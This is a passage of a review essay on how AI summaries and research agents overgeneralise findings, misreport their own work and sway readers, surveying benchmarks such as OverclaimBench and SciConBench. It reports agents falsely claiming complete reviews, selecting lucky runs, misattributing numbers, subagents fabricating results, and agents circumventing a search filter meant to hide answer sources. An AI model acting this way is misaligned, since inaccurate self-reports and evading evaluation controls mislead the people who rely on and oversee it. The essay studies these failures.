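The coding is strict, since a change of tense is enough to count. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. In one of their examples, the researchers had written that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease, and Claude wrote that the diet "should be considered". A doctor would probably act the same way on either wording. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, but the overall rates don't separate serious changes from minor ones.

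### How human writers compare

Because human writers also overstate findings, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 600 AI summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that medical experts write for other experts. The AI summaries were significantly more general than the articles, while the human summaries were not. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for human ones.

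The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee describe it as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will wrongly take to mean five times as many. If a quarter of the human summaries had general conclusions, the odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 4.85 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62 percent of the AI summaries, which is about two and a half times as many. The comparison also included no Claude models, and a digest by experts is a demanding standard. Summaries by university press offices, for example, might well have been closer to the AI's.

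The best-known figures on spin come from Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*. They examined 72 reports of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and looked for wording that drew attention away from this, such as emphasis on a more favourable secondary result. They found spin in the conclusions of 58 percent of the abstracts and in 18 percent of the titles.

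The 58 percent and the 26 to 73 percent measure different things, so they don't show that people and AI models distort research equally. Boutron and colleagues compared each paper with its own data, and they chose trials whose authors had the most reason to spin. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the overgeneralisation that models added to abstracts people had already written. A reader of an AI summary may therefore get both the human spin and the AI's overgeneralisation.

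Models don't seem to be good at filtering out spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested them on pairs of medical abstracts, one with spin and one without. The models' interpretations of the results generally differed more between the two versions than human experts' did.

Some comparisons are more favourable to AI. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), evaluators gave summaries by specialists an average of 9.14 out of 10 for correctness and summaries by a Claude Sonnet model 9.12. They rated the specialists' summaries as somewhat more useful, but that difference was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with Claude's good results in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. An overall correctness score may also barely change when a summary omits a qualifier, because the sentence can still look right without it.

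### Current research agents

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and nobody appears to have repeated their study on the newer ones. Some evidence suggests that the tendency persists. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, including conclusions about whole categories. ChatGPT-5 preferred such general wording for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disfavoured it.

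The closest evidence on current systems comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which studies agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. The paper uses "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than those documents warrant as a whole.

To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored its smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On four sets of research questions, 23 to 32 percent of conclusions from two GPT-5.6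 models reached that level, compared with 45 to 60 percent from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent from Gemini Deep Research.

These percentages are rough. A human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. Claude did best in the 2025 study but worse than GPT here, so the earlier study's advice to prefer Claude for summarising science may not apply to newer models or longer reports.

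Checking citations one at a time would miss many of these conclusions. In one report, an agent claimed that combining three techniques would let very large models run without a matching rise in delay. The cited documents showed that each technique can cut costs in some settings, but none tested all three together.

The wording of a request may matter too. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two approaches looked more promising and why, since it tends to drop qualifications to justify its choice. This is only an observation from examples, but researchers deciding what to work on next are likely to ask this sort of question.

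This is partly because agents often don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, so they worked largely from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
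|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Unlike the 2025 request for accuracy, these instructions helped. They helped most when the model had the full documents, presumably because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen. Even in the best condition, a quarter of Sonnet's conclusions claimed too much.

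### Agents against Cochrane reviews

An agent can report its sources accurately and still mislead if it picks the wrong ones. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents' answers with conclusions that experts reached independently. Its benchmark, SciConBench, draws on Cochrane reviews, in which specialists gather the studies on a medical question, grade their quality and write a short conclusion. The benchmark began with about 9,110 questions and grows as Cochrane publishes new reviews. Jung and colleagues tested agents on 268 of these questions, all from reviews newer than the training data of the models in their main comparison.

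They broke each answer into single facts and used an AI judge to compare these with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the answer covers. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If it covers three of the experts' ten facts, its recall is 0.3. The overall score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.34.

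The best agent in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, also scored 0.34 on average. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.41.

Even these figures took some effort to get, because the Cochrane reviews are online. Jung explains on a Princeton blog that the logs showed agents looking for the reviews despite instructions not to. The team then built a "clean room", a set of search tools that filters out Cochrane pages and anything published after the relevant review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by requesting a review from a medical database under an identifier it had memorised, so the team had to block that method too. Every system scored lower in the clean room, including o3-deep-research, which had scored 0.51 without it.

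Finding a good review is a legitimate way for an agent to answer a researcher's question, but it didn't guarantee an accurate report of the review. Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer products without the clean room. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, did best, but 51 percent of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. The figures for Google's AI Overview and AI Mode were 56 and 59 percent.

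Even a true fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, so an F1 of 0.34 doesn't mean that two thirds of an answer is false. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for precision agreed with each other only 69 percent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them about as often. Jung and colleagues didn't have a second team of experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows how well people would score.

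In 18 of the 20 logs that Jung and colleagues examined closely, the agent went wrong when drawing a conclusion from its evidence. Some agents overstated evidence that was "very uncertain" (spin), and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved (fabrication). Poor searching or poor choice of sources contributed in only 6 of the 20.

### Missing negative results

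The dulaglutide summary left out a null result, meaning a finding of no effect. Null results are already scarce in the literature that models learn from. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Chauhan argues that AI research systems will amplify this gap when they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge the results, and puts the combined effect at a factor of 2.18. That number is the product of three multipliers that Chauhan chose as plausible, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

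There is better evidence about the hypotheses that models propose. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the question behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave these questions to 26 language models, which proposed hypotheses without seeing those of the preprint authors. Then 6,749 of these authors rated AI hypotheses for the questions from their own papers.

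Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on memory". Their results are a little weaker. Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and every model did so less often still. (An abstract that goes further than the paper behind it is, of course, just what Boutron and colleagues were counting.)

This finding comes from a classifier, not from the scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues trained it to recognise explicit claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference, and ran it on the human and model hypotheses. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers. Some authors may have framed a null hypothesis after seeing a null result, whereas the models proposed theirs without any results.

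Even so, the finding fits the concern about lists of suggested next steps. An agent that seldom proposes "this makes no difference" is unlikely to suggest testing whether penalty training has any effect. Judging by the ratings, researchers may not object, because the scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own.

To look for an effect on the literature as a whole, Bao and colleagues also ran their classifier on the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, about three quarters of the abstracts contained no null claim. That share had been falling for years, possibly because of reforms such as registering studies in advance. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share rose in both fields, and more sharply in medicine, where AI is more common.

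Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models, but the timing alone can't establish that. They had no comparison group of papers written without AI, and other things changed in those years. In medicine, for instance, the surge of pandemic research was ending. Their measure of AI use also counts papers that have AI as a method or topic, whether or not a chatbot was used to write them. The classifier works from the words in a sentence, so it could miss null results if AI-edited abstracts phrase them differently.

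If AI did cause the rise, it could have done so in at least two ways. Chatbots may be cutting null results from abstracts while the papers still report them, which would be the same fault as in the dulaglutide summary. Researchers could check for this by comparing abstracts with the full papers. Alternatively, researchers may be testing fewer null hypotheses, which would be harder to fix because there would be no missing result to restore.

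It is also uncertain why models avoid null hypotheses. The obvious explanation is that they learn from a literature with few null results, but training on human approval could have a similar effect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing whether models have become too optimistic by giving them the designs of several hundred completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. The paper only outlines the experiment.

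### From changed texts to changed conclusions

All of these studies compare texts, some of them written by experts. They show that models often strengthen claims and drop limits, but they can't show that any reader was misled. A cardiologist may read "lowers the risk" and "was associated with a lower risk" in the same way, because she knows what kind of study produced both. She may also distrust AI summaries and open the paper. A reader from another field might take "effective and safe" at face value.

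A summary can also pass all these comparisons and still mislead, for example by putting a minor result first. And a faithful summary of a spun abstract may leave a reader with a false belief, but the AI has not steered her if she would have got the same belief from the abstract.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI literature tools report how much they have removed and how easily a reader could recover it. A researcher could learn from such a label that a summary left out most of the limitations, but the label wouldn't show whether she then looked them up or whether they changed her mind. Finding that out takes experiments on readers, such as those that have used product reviews and repeated AI retellings.

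## How research agents report their own work

Few readers compare a research agent's report with its run log. Several teams have now done so for large numbers of reports.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, each agent reviewed a folder of files and wrote a one-page brief. The five tasks were to find the security risks in a billing service, vet the configuration of a company's servers, decide whether payments software was ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and turn a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. Each set of files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every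 commercial model, so the work was long but feasible.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The test was lenient, because a file counted as opened if one distinctive line from it appeared in anything the agent saw. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. The table shows six of the models, and its last three columns cover only incomplete reviews.

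| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

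In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra's report was misleading in a subtler way. It truthfully said that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but an agent can compile a file without seeing what is in it, and Terra had left 85 of the modules unopened. Claude Opus 5 showed in one run that candour takes little effort. It wrote that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and it named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its account.

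### A definition without intent

Smyth and colleagues identify overclaiming by comparing the agent's final response with its transcript, so nobody has to guess what the agent believed or wanted. Counting the files Sonnet opened is enough to show that its sentence about the proofs was an overclaim, while calling the sentence a lie would require showing that Sonnet knew it was false. The definition doesn't cover the quality of the review, so an agent that reads one file, says so and misses every problem has not overclaimed.

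This is useful for studying unintended steering, because a reader who trusts the sentence is equally misinformed whatever produced it. It also means the benchmark can't distinguish careless reports from deceitful ones, so some of the 80.4 percent could in principle be deliberate.

A program recorded which files the agents opened, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each brief alongside the list of unopened files to decide whether the brief disclosed the omission. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91 percent of them. Most of the inconsistency was over whether an agent had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the unopened files, and both count as misleading. However, they report no comparison with human verdicts, so the judge's consistency does not show that its verdicts were correct.

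The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with evidence scattered across many files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The 67.9 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of all agent work is incomplete.

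### What a false claim of completeness hides

Each set of files contained between one and four planted defects, such as a billing system that stored full card numbers or a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent, so the first rate is about 1.8 times the second. (In their discussion, Smyth and colleagues write that overclaiming runs were 1.8 times more likely to miss at least one defect, which is a different quantity.)

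The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 1.8 percent of the rest. The agents that admitted their gaps missed the largest share of defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. The claim does affect what the reader does next. A mathematician who learns that 113 proofs are unread can ask someone to read them, but if she reads in the brief that the agent read all 240, she has no reason to.

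Agents that opened a file didn't always report its contents accurately either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without flagging the change, then approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have recalled a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. The equivalent in an experiment would be an agent that reports the result it expected instead of the one it obtained.

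How often a reader receives a misleading brief also depends on how often the agent finishes the job. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agents to split the work among subagents, which are additional AI agents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. They conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. That is fair for the incomplete reviews, but across all 600 runs in each group, the share of misleading briefs fell from 46 to 30.5 percent. A researcher deciding how to run her agent would probably care more about this overall rate.

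### The best of many runs

An audit like OverclaimBench would have passed the report on penalty training, because the agent did run the variant it described. Detecting variants left out of a report requires looking at how agents choose among their results.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in two systems that produce complete research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and the task is to work out whether it obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

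Researchers normally split data of this kind into three parts. They train a model on one part, use a second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and save the third (the test set) for a final measurement. In both systems, the mechanism that decided which experiments to report had access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues found that it systematically favoured experiments that did well on the test, even when their training or validation results were weak. Luck inflates a test score selected this way, for the same reason that it inflates the best score among 20 variants.

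This may be the clearest example of unintended steering in the literature. As in ScientistTwo, the experiments are selected before drafting starts, so the model can describe every experiment it receives accurately and still produce a misleading paper.

The other tests found less serious problems with the two systems. Neither system used the test data for training, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either chose metrics to make its results look better. When the systems had to pick four benchmarks out of twenty, they preferred those with high published scores or those at the top of the list, rather than those that suited their own methods. But both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper.

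Those systems are now old, but newer agents have made the same kind of selection. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of InnovationEval, a study David Owen published at Epoch AI in October 2026. The agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing this in passing or not at all. Without the disallowed selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

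Reporting the best run for each dataset inflates results more than reporting the single run with the best average. Suppose an agent trains ten copies of a model that differ only by chance, and tests each copy on three datasets. The true score is 70 on every dataset, and random noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agent reports the copy with the highest average, that average will be about 71.8. If it reports the highest score on each dataset, whichever copy it came from, the average will be about 73.1. That is about three points above the true score, and probably no single copy averaged that high.

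According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the transcripts show that the agents were aware of the practice. This makes InnovationEval a borderline case of *unintended* steering. An agent can know that it picked the best run without intending to fool anyone, but these agents had the information for a candid report and left most of it out.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared every paper with the agent's code and result files. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed its integrity check. A paper could fail on a single criterion, so the pass rate alone doesn't show what went wrong in the other 114, or whether the agents invented their results.

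The paper's description didn't match the code in 52 percent of the relevant checks, and the judge couldn't trace a number to its source in 38 percent. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge found overt cheating, such as writing a desired value straight into the code, in about 1 percent of the checks for it. It found selective reporting in only 5 percent of the relevant checks, far less than InnovationEval would suggest, although the tasks and auditing methods were different.

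Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the rest, 158 had proper support and 53 did not. The annotators found 47 of the unsupported numbers elsewhere in the agent's files, where they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six appeared nowhere. When the researchers weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the misplaced ones made up 81 percent of the unsupported total. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline, the ordinary method it was compared with. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three.

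They conclude that agents misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them, but another of their results makes this less certain. To calibrate an automated checker, they altered reported numbers slightly, changing 0.4583 to 0.4590 for example, and found 88 percent of the altered numbers in the agents' files. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by accident, and the annotators would then have counted it as misattributed. In at least one of their examples, the only match for a reported result was a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. A match is less likely to be a coincidence when it comes from a closely related result, as with the baseline score, but the share of invented numbers could still be higher than 19 percent.

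The direction of the errors matters more for steering. If misplaced numbers usually make the proposed method look better, they push readers towards it, whereas random errors mostly add noise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report the direction. Giving a method the baseline's score could make it look better or worse, depending on which did better.

OverclaimBench also used a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, to regrade 30 of the papers. Each judge was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated a grading, but the second passed 12 papers and the first only 6. The first judge's consistency is therefore weak evidence that a different judge, or a person, would reach the same verdicts.

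The papers by Claude Opus 5.5 suggest another way that checking can go wrong. The first judge examined only two or three numbers per paper, and for this agent most of them held up. The automated checker examined all the numbers and confirmed a source for only 14 percent, compared with 63 and 76 percent for the two OpenAI agents. The automated checker misses many numbers that do have a source, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who checks only the headline result could trust the rest of the paper too much.

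### Overselling work that is hard to check

So far, the audits have mostly tested statements that can be checked against a log, such as which files an agent opened or how many times it repeated an experiment. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a broader problem in a forum post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He wrote that agents oversell incomplete work, especially when it is hard to check, and behave as though they were optimising for "apparent success" instead of actual success or honesty.

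This is a practitioner's report, so it can't establish how often agents do this. A person who uses agents heavily will also remember the times they let him down. But his account prompted Smyth and colleagues to measure part of what he described, and their results fit it.

The audits could measure only the easy-to-check part of agents' work, so they provide no evidence on whether agents oversell hard-to-check work even more. Agents may well do so, since a reviewer is less likely to catch them.

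Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer (not of all sessions).

An agent's report can look more finished than the work behind it, perhaps partly because agents are better at communication than at some other research tasks. According to OpenAI's internal figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), its agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks between August and October 2026, but only 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These tasks may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour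 research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. TechRadar also notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

### Agents that dropped their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that the character of its incoming data had changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

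The agents' reporting was better than their research. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model output and all the code, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and abandoned them in favour of negative results. In the persona project, the agent tested a rival method with an identical training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. In the other project, repeating the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

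This surprised Kirgis and colleagues. Before sharing any results, they had surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Of the eleven counted on this question, seven expected the agent to cherry-pick results or to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant. Four expected it to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded.

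On five occasions during the projects, a subagent made up or misrepresented results. The lead agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, and it caught all five false reports before they reached the final draft. Lead agents don't always check subagents' work, however. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's written acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

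The final papers weren't safe to rely on either. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Overstating a failure can steer researchers as much as overstating a success. A group that believed this paper might drop a promising line of work because of a handful of small experiments.

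The agents also gave some evidence more weight than it deserved. They had access to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient recommended accepting early drafts while the others were far more critical. Both agents cited the favourable review as important context in their final reports. They responded to criticism of the papers by adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he couldn't tell what the agent had done.

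### Why the audits disagree

The choice of model can't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research for Kirgis and colleagues, and it was also one of the nine agents in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its fifteen papers passed the integrity check.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the auditors counted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that concealed or misrepresented results to tell a better story. The judge in *Into the Unknown* could fail a paper for describing 320 rounds of training as 400. Someone who reads six days of logs for signs of concealment could easily miss a number from the wrong run, and a check of every number in the two rejected papers might find similar errors.

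The working conditions also differed. In the two case studies, the agents knew they would be graded as conference authors, and AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts. Once a reviewer has attacked an unsupported claim, the easiest response is to weaken the claim, and the agents did this again and again. In OverclaimBench, nobody questioned the agent's brief.

What counts as finishing the task may matter most. In OverclaimBench, the agent had to deliver a complete review, and claiming to have done so takes far less effort than reading 519 documents. In InnovationEval, it needed a high score, which it could get from a lucky run. In the case studies, it needed a paper, and a negative result was enough for one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their design gave the agents no option to abstain, which may have encouraged them to settle early on a negative result. Some of their collaborators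 even thought this resembled reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what it is meant to measure.

On this reading, the agents in all three studies took an easy route to something that looked finished, and in the case studies that route happened to involve reporting their failures accurately. This is consistent with Greenblatt's description and with the argument that training on human approval rewards work for looking complete. But this explanation was formed after the fact, and it is flexible enough to fit both honest and misleading reports. A fairer test would give the same agents the same question with and without a reviewer, or with and without permission to stop and report that they had found nothing.

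Chance could also explain much of this result. Kirgis and colleagues base their account on two main runs and a repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. If half of all such projects involved cherry-picking, three in a row would still be free of it one time in eight.

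## Experiments on people who read AI summaries

A misleading summary steers a researcher only if she believes it or acts on it. Psychologists and computer scientists test this influence by randomly assigning people to different accounts of the same thing, such as a camera or a road accident, and comparing what they believe, remember or choose. None of the experiments described here used reports of research, and most participants were members of the public.

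The experiments also differ in where the misleading text came from. Some used summaries that a language model wrote in response to an ordinary request. In others, the researchers deliberately made a summary wrong or one-sided, because a large difference is easier to measure. Both kinds can show that readers follow an AI's account, but only the first gives direct evidence about unintended steering. The size of that problem also depends on how often models write misleading summaries in normal use.

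### Product reviews that changed their tone

The experiment by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, comes closest to the first kind. They had 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or language models' summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the original reviews.

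The paper and the university both understate the difference by describing the first group as 32 percent more likely to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes that group about 62 percent more likely to buy.

Nobody asked the models to promote anything. But the researchers picked examples in which the framing had changed drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so they measured the effect of unusually bad summaries. The sample was also small, at 70 people. If half of them had read the summaries and each person had given one answer, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way. The summaries probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain.

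Alessa and colleagues measured how often models change the tone of a text by having them summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the two labels differed.

| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
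| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |

The average is 26.4 percent. Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Gemma and Qwen, after a peer reviewer asked about them. These two changed the tone of the interviews far more often than the four older models did. All six are now either small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that run research agents today.

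The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) breaks the changes down by direction for the four older models. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the review summaries turned a negative review positive. If those alone affected purchases, and each raised the chance of buying by 32 percentage points, the average chance of buying across all summaries would rise by about half a point. Summaries that toned down praise would reduce that increase. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9 percent of the reviews sound more positive and 8.1 percent sound more negative.

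So the 84 percent doesn't mean that AI summaries generally make people buy more. A shopper who reads one of the reversed summaries may still make a bad purchase, even if another shopper is misled in the opposite direction. Errors in research agents' reports may cancel out less, because an agent that always reports its best run errs in the same direction every time.

Some of the changes in tone may not be real. In one of the paper's examples, a long review of a tablet opens with praise and ends with the customer returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept some of the praise, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but many people would call both negative. A peer reviewer made the same objection more generally, saying that many texts mix good and bad points but the method gives each only one label.

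Even a summary with the right overall tone can give too much weight to one part of its source. In 10.1 percent of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the text noticeably more than the middle third. If an agent's run log starts with a promising result and later records why it didn't hold up, such a summary would give too little weight to the later explanation.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked consistently. When they instructed Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser, the share of reviews with a changed tone rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent, and the share of interviews fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent. The best remedy for reviews, making the model less likely to use negative words, lowered the share from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, which could be chance. This remedy would also suit research reports poorly, because negative results are already the part most likely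 to be left out.

Govers and colleagues, in a study cited by Wang and co-workers at the University of Illinois, found that AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. Similarly, if a research agent describes the evidence as "mixed" when two research groups contradict each other, a researcher may not realise that there is a dispute to settle.

### Reading the summary first

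Researchers usually read an agent's report before the underlying data, if they look at the data at all. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order matters, again with Amazon products. The 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on five-point scales after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

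The researchers reversed judgements in Amazon's AI overviews by hand, so that a camera described as having fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews, including the two in which the summary contradicted the reviews.

On average, participants moved their opinion of a product 0.64 points towards the summary. The table shows the shift in each situation, calculated from the study's statistical model for a participant whose earlier rating was average.

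| When participants read the summary | Shift after a positive summary | Shift after a negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| After the reviews | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

The negative summaries may have had more effect partly because ratings had more room to fall than to rise. People who have just read a seller's description probably think fairly well of the product, so their ratings can't go up much further on a five-point scale. The result therefore doesn't establish that bad news always has more effect than good news. If bad news does have more effect in research too, an agent that leaves out its failures withholds the information that would have changed the reader's mind the most.

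A summary had more influence when it came first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. A sensible reader would be moved less by a second source that agrees with the first, since it adds little, but this should have weakened the reviews too. The reviews also moved people about 0.7 points more than the summary did when the two sources conflicted, but there was no reliable difference when they agreed.

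That is fairly good news for a researcher who reads the report before the data, because she may still change her mind. But the survey showed participants only four reviews, while she has to choose to open a run log that can be thousands of times longer. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click the links below it.

Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. People evidently don't know very accurately what changed their minds. If a laboratory asked its researchers whether the wording of agents' reports affects their decisions, they could sincerely say no even when it does.

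### Summaries that give one side

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied four publicly debated health issues rather than product ratings, which are partly a matter of taste. They showed 2,004 people mock search results pages. One group saw no AI summary, and the other groups saw one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

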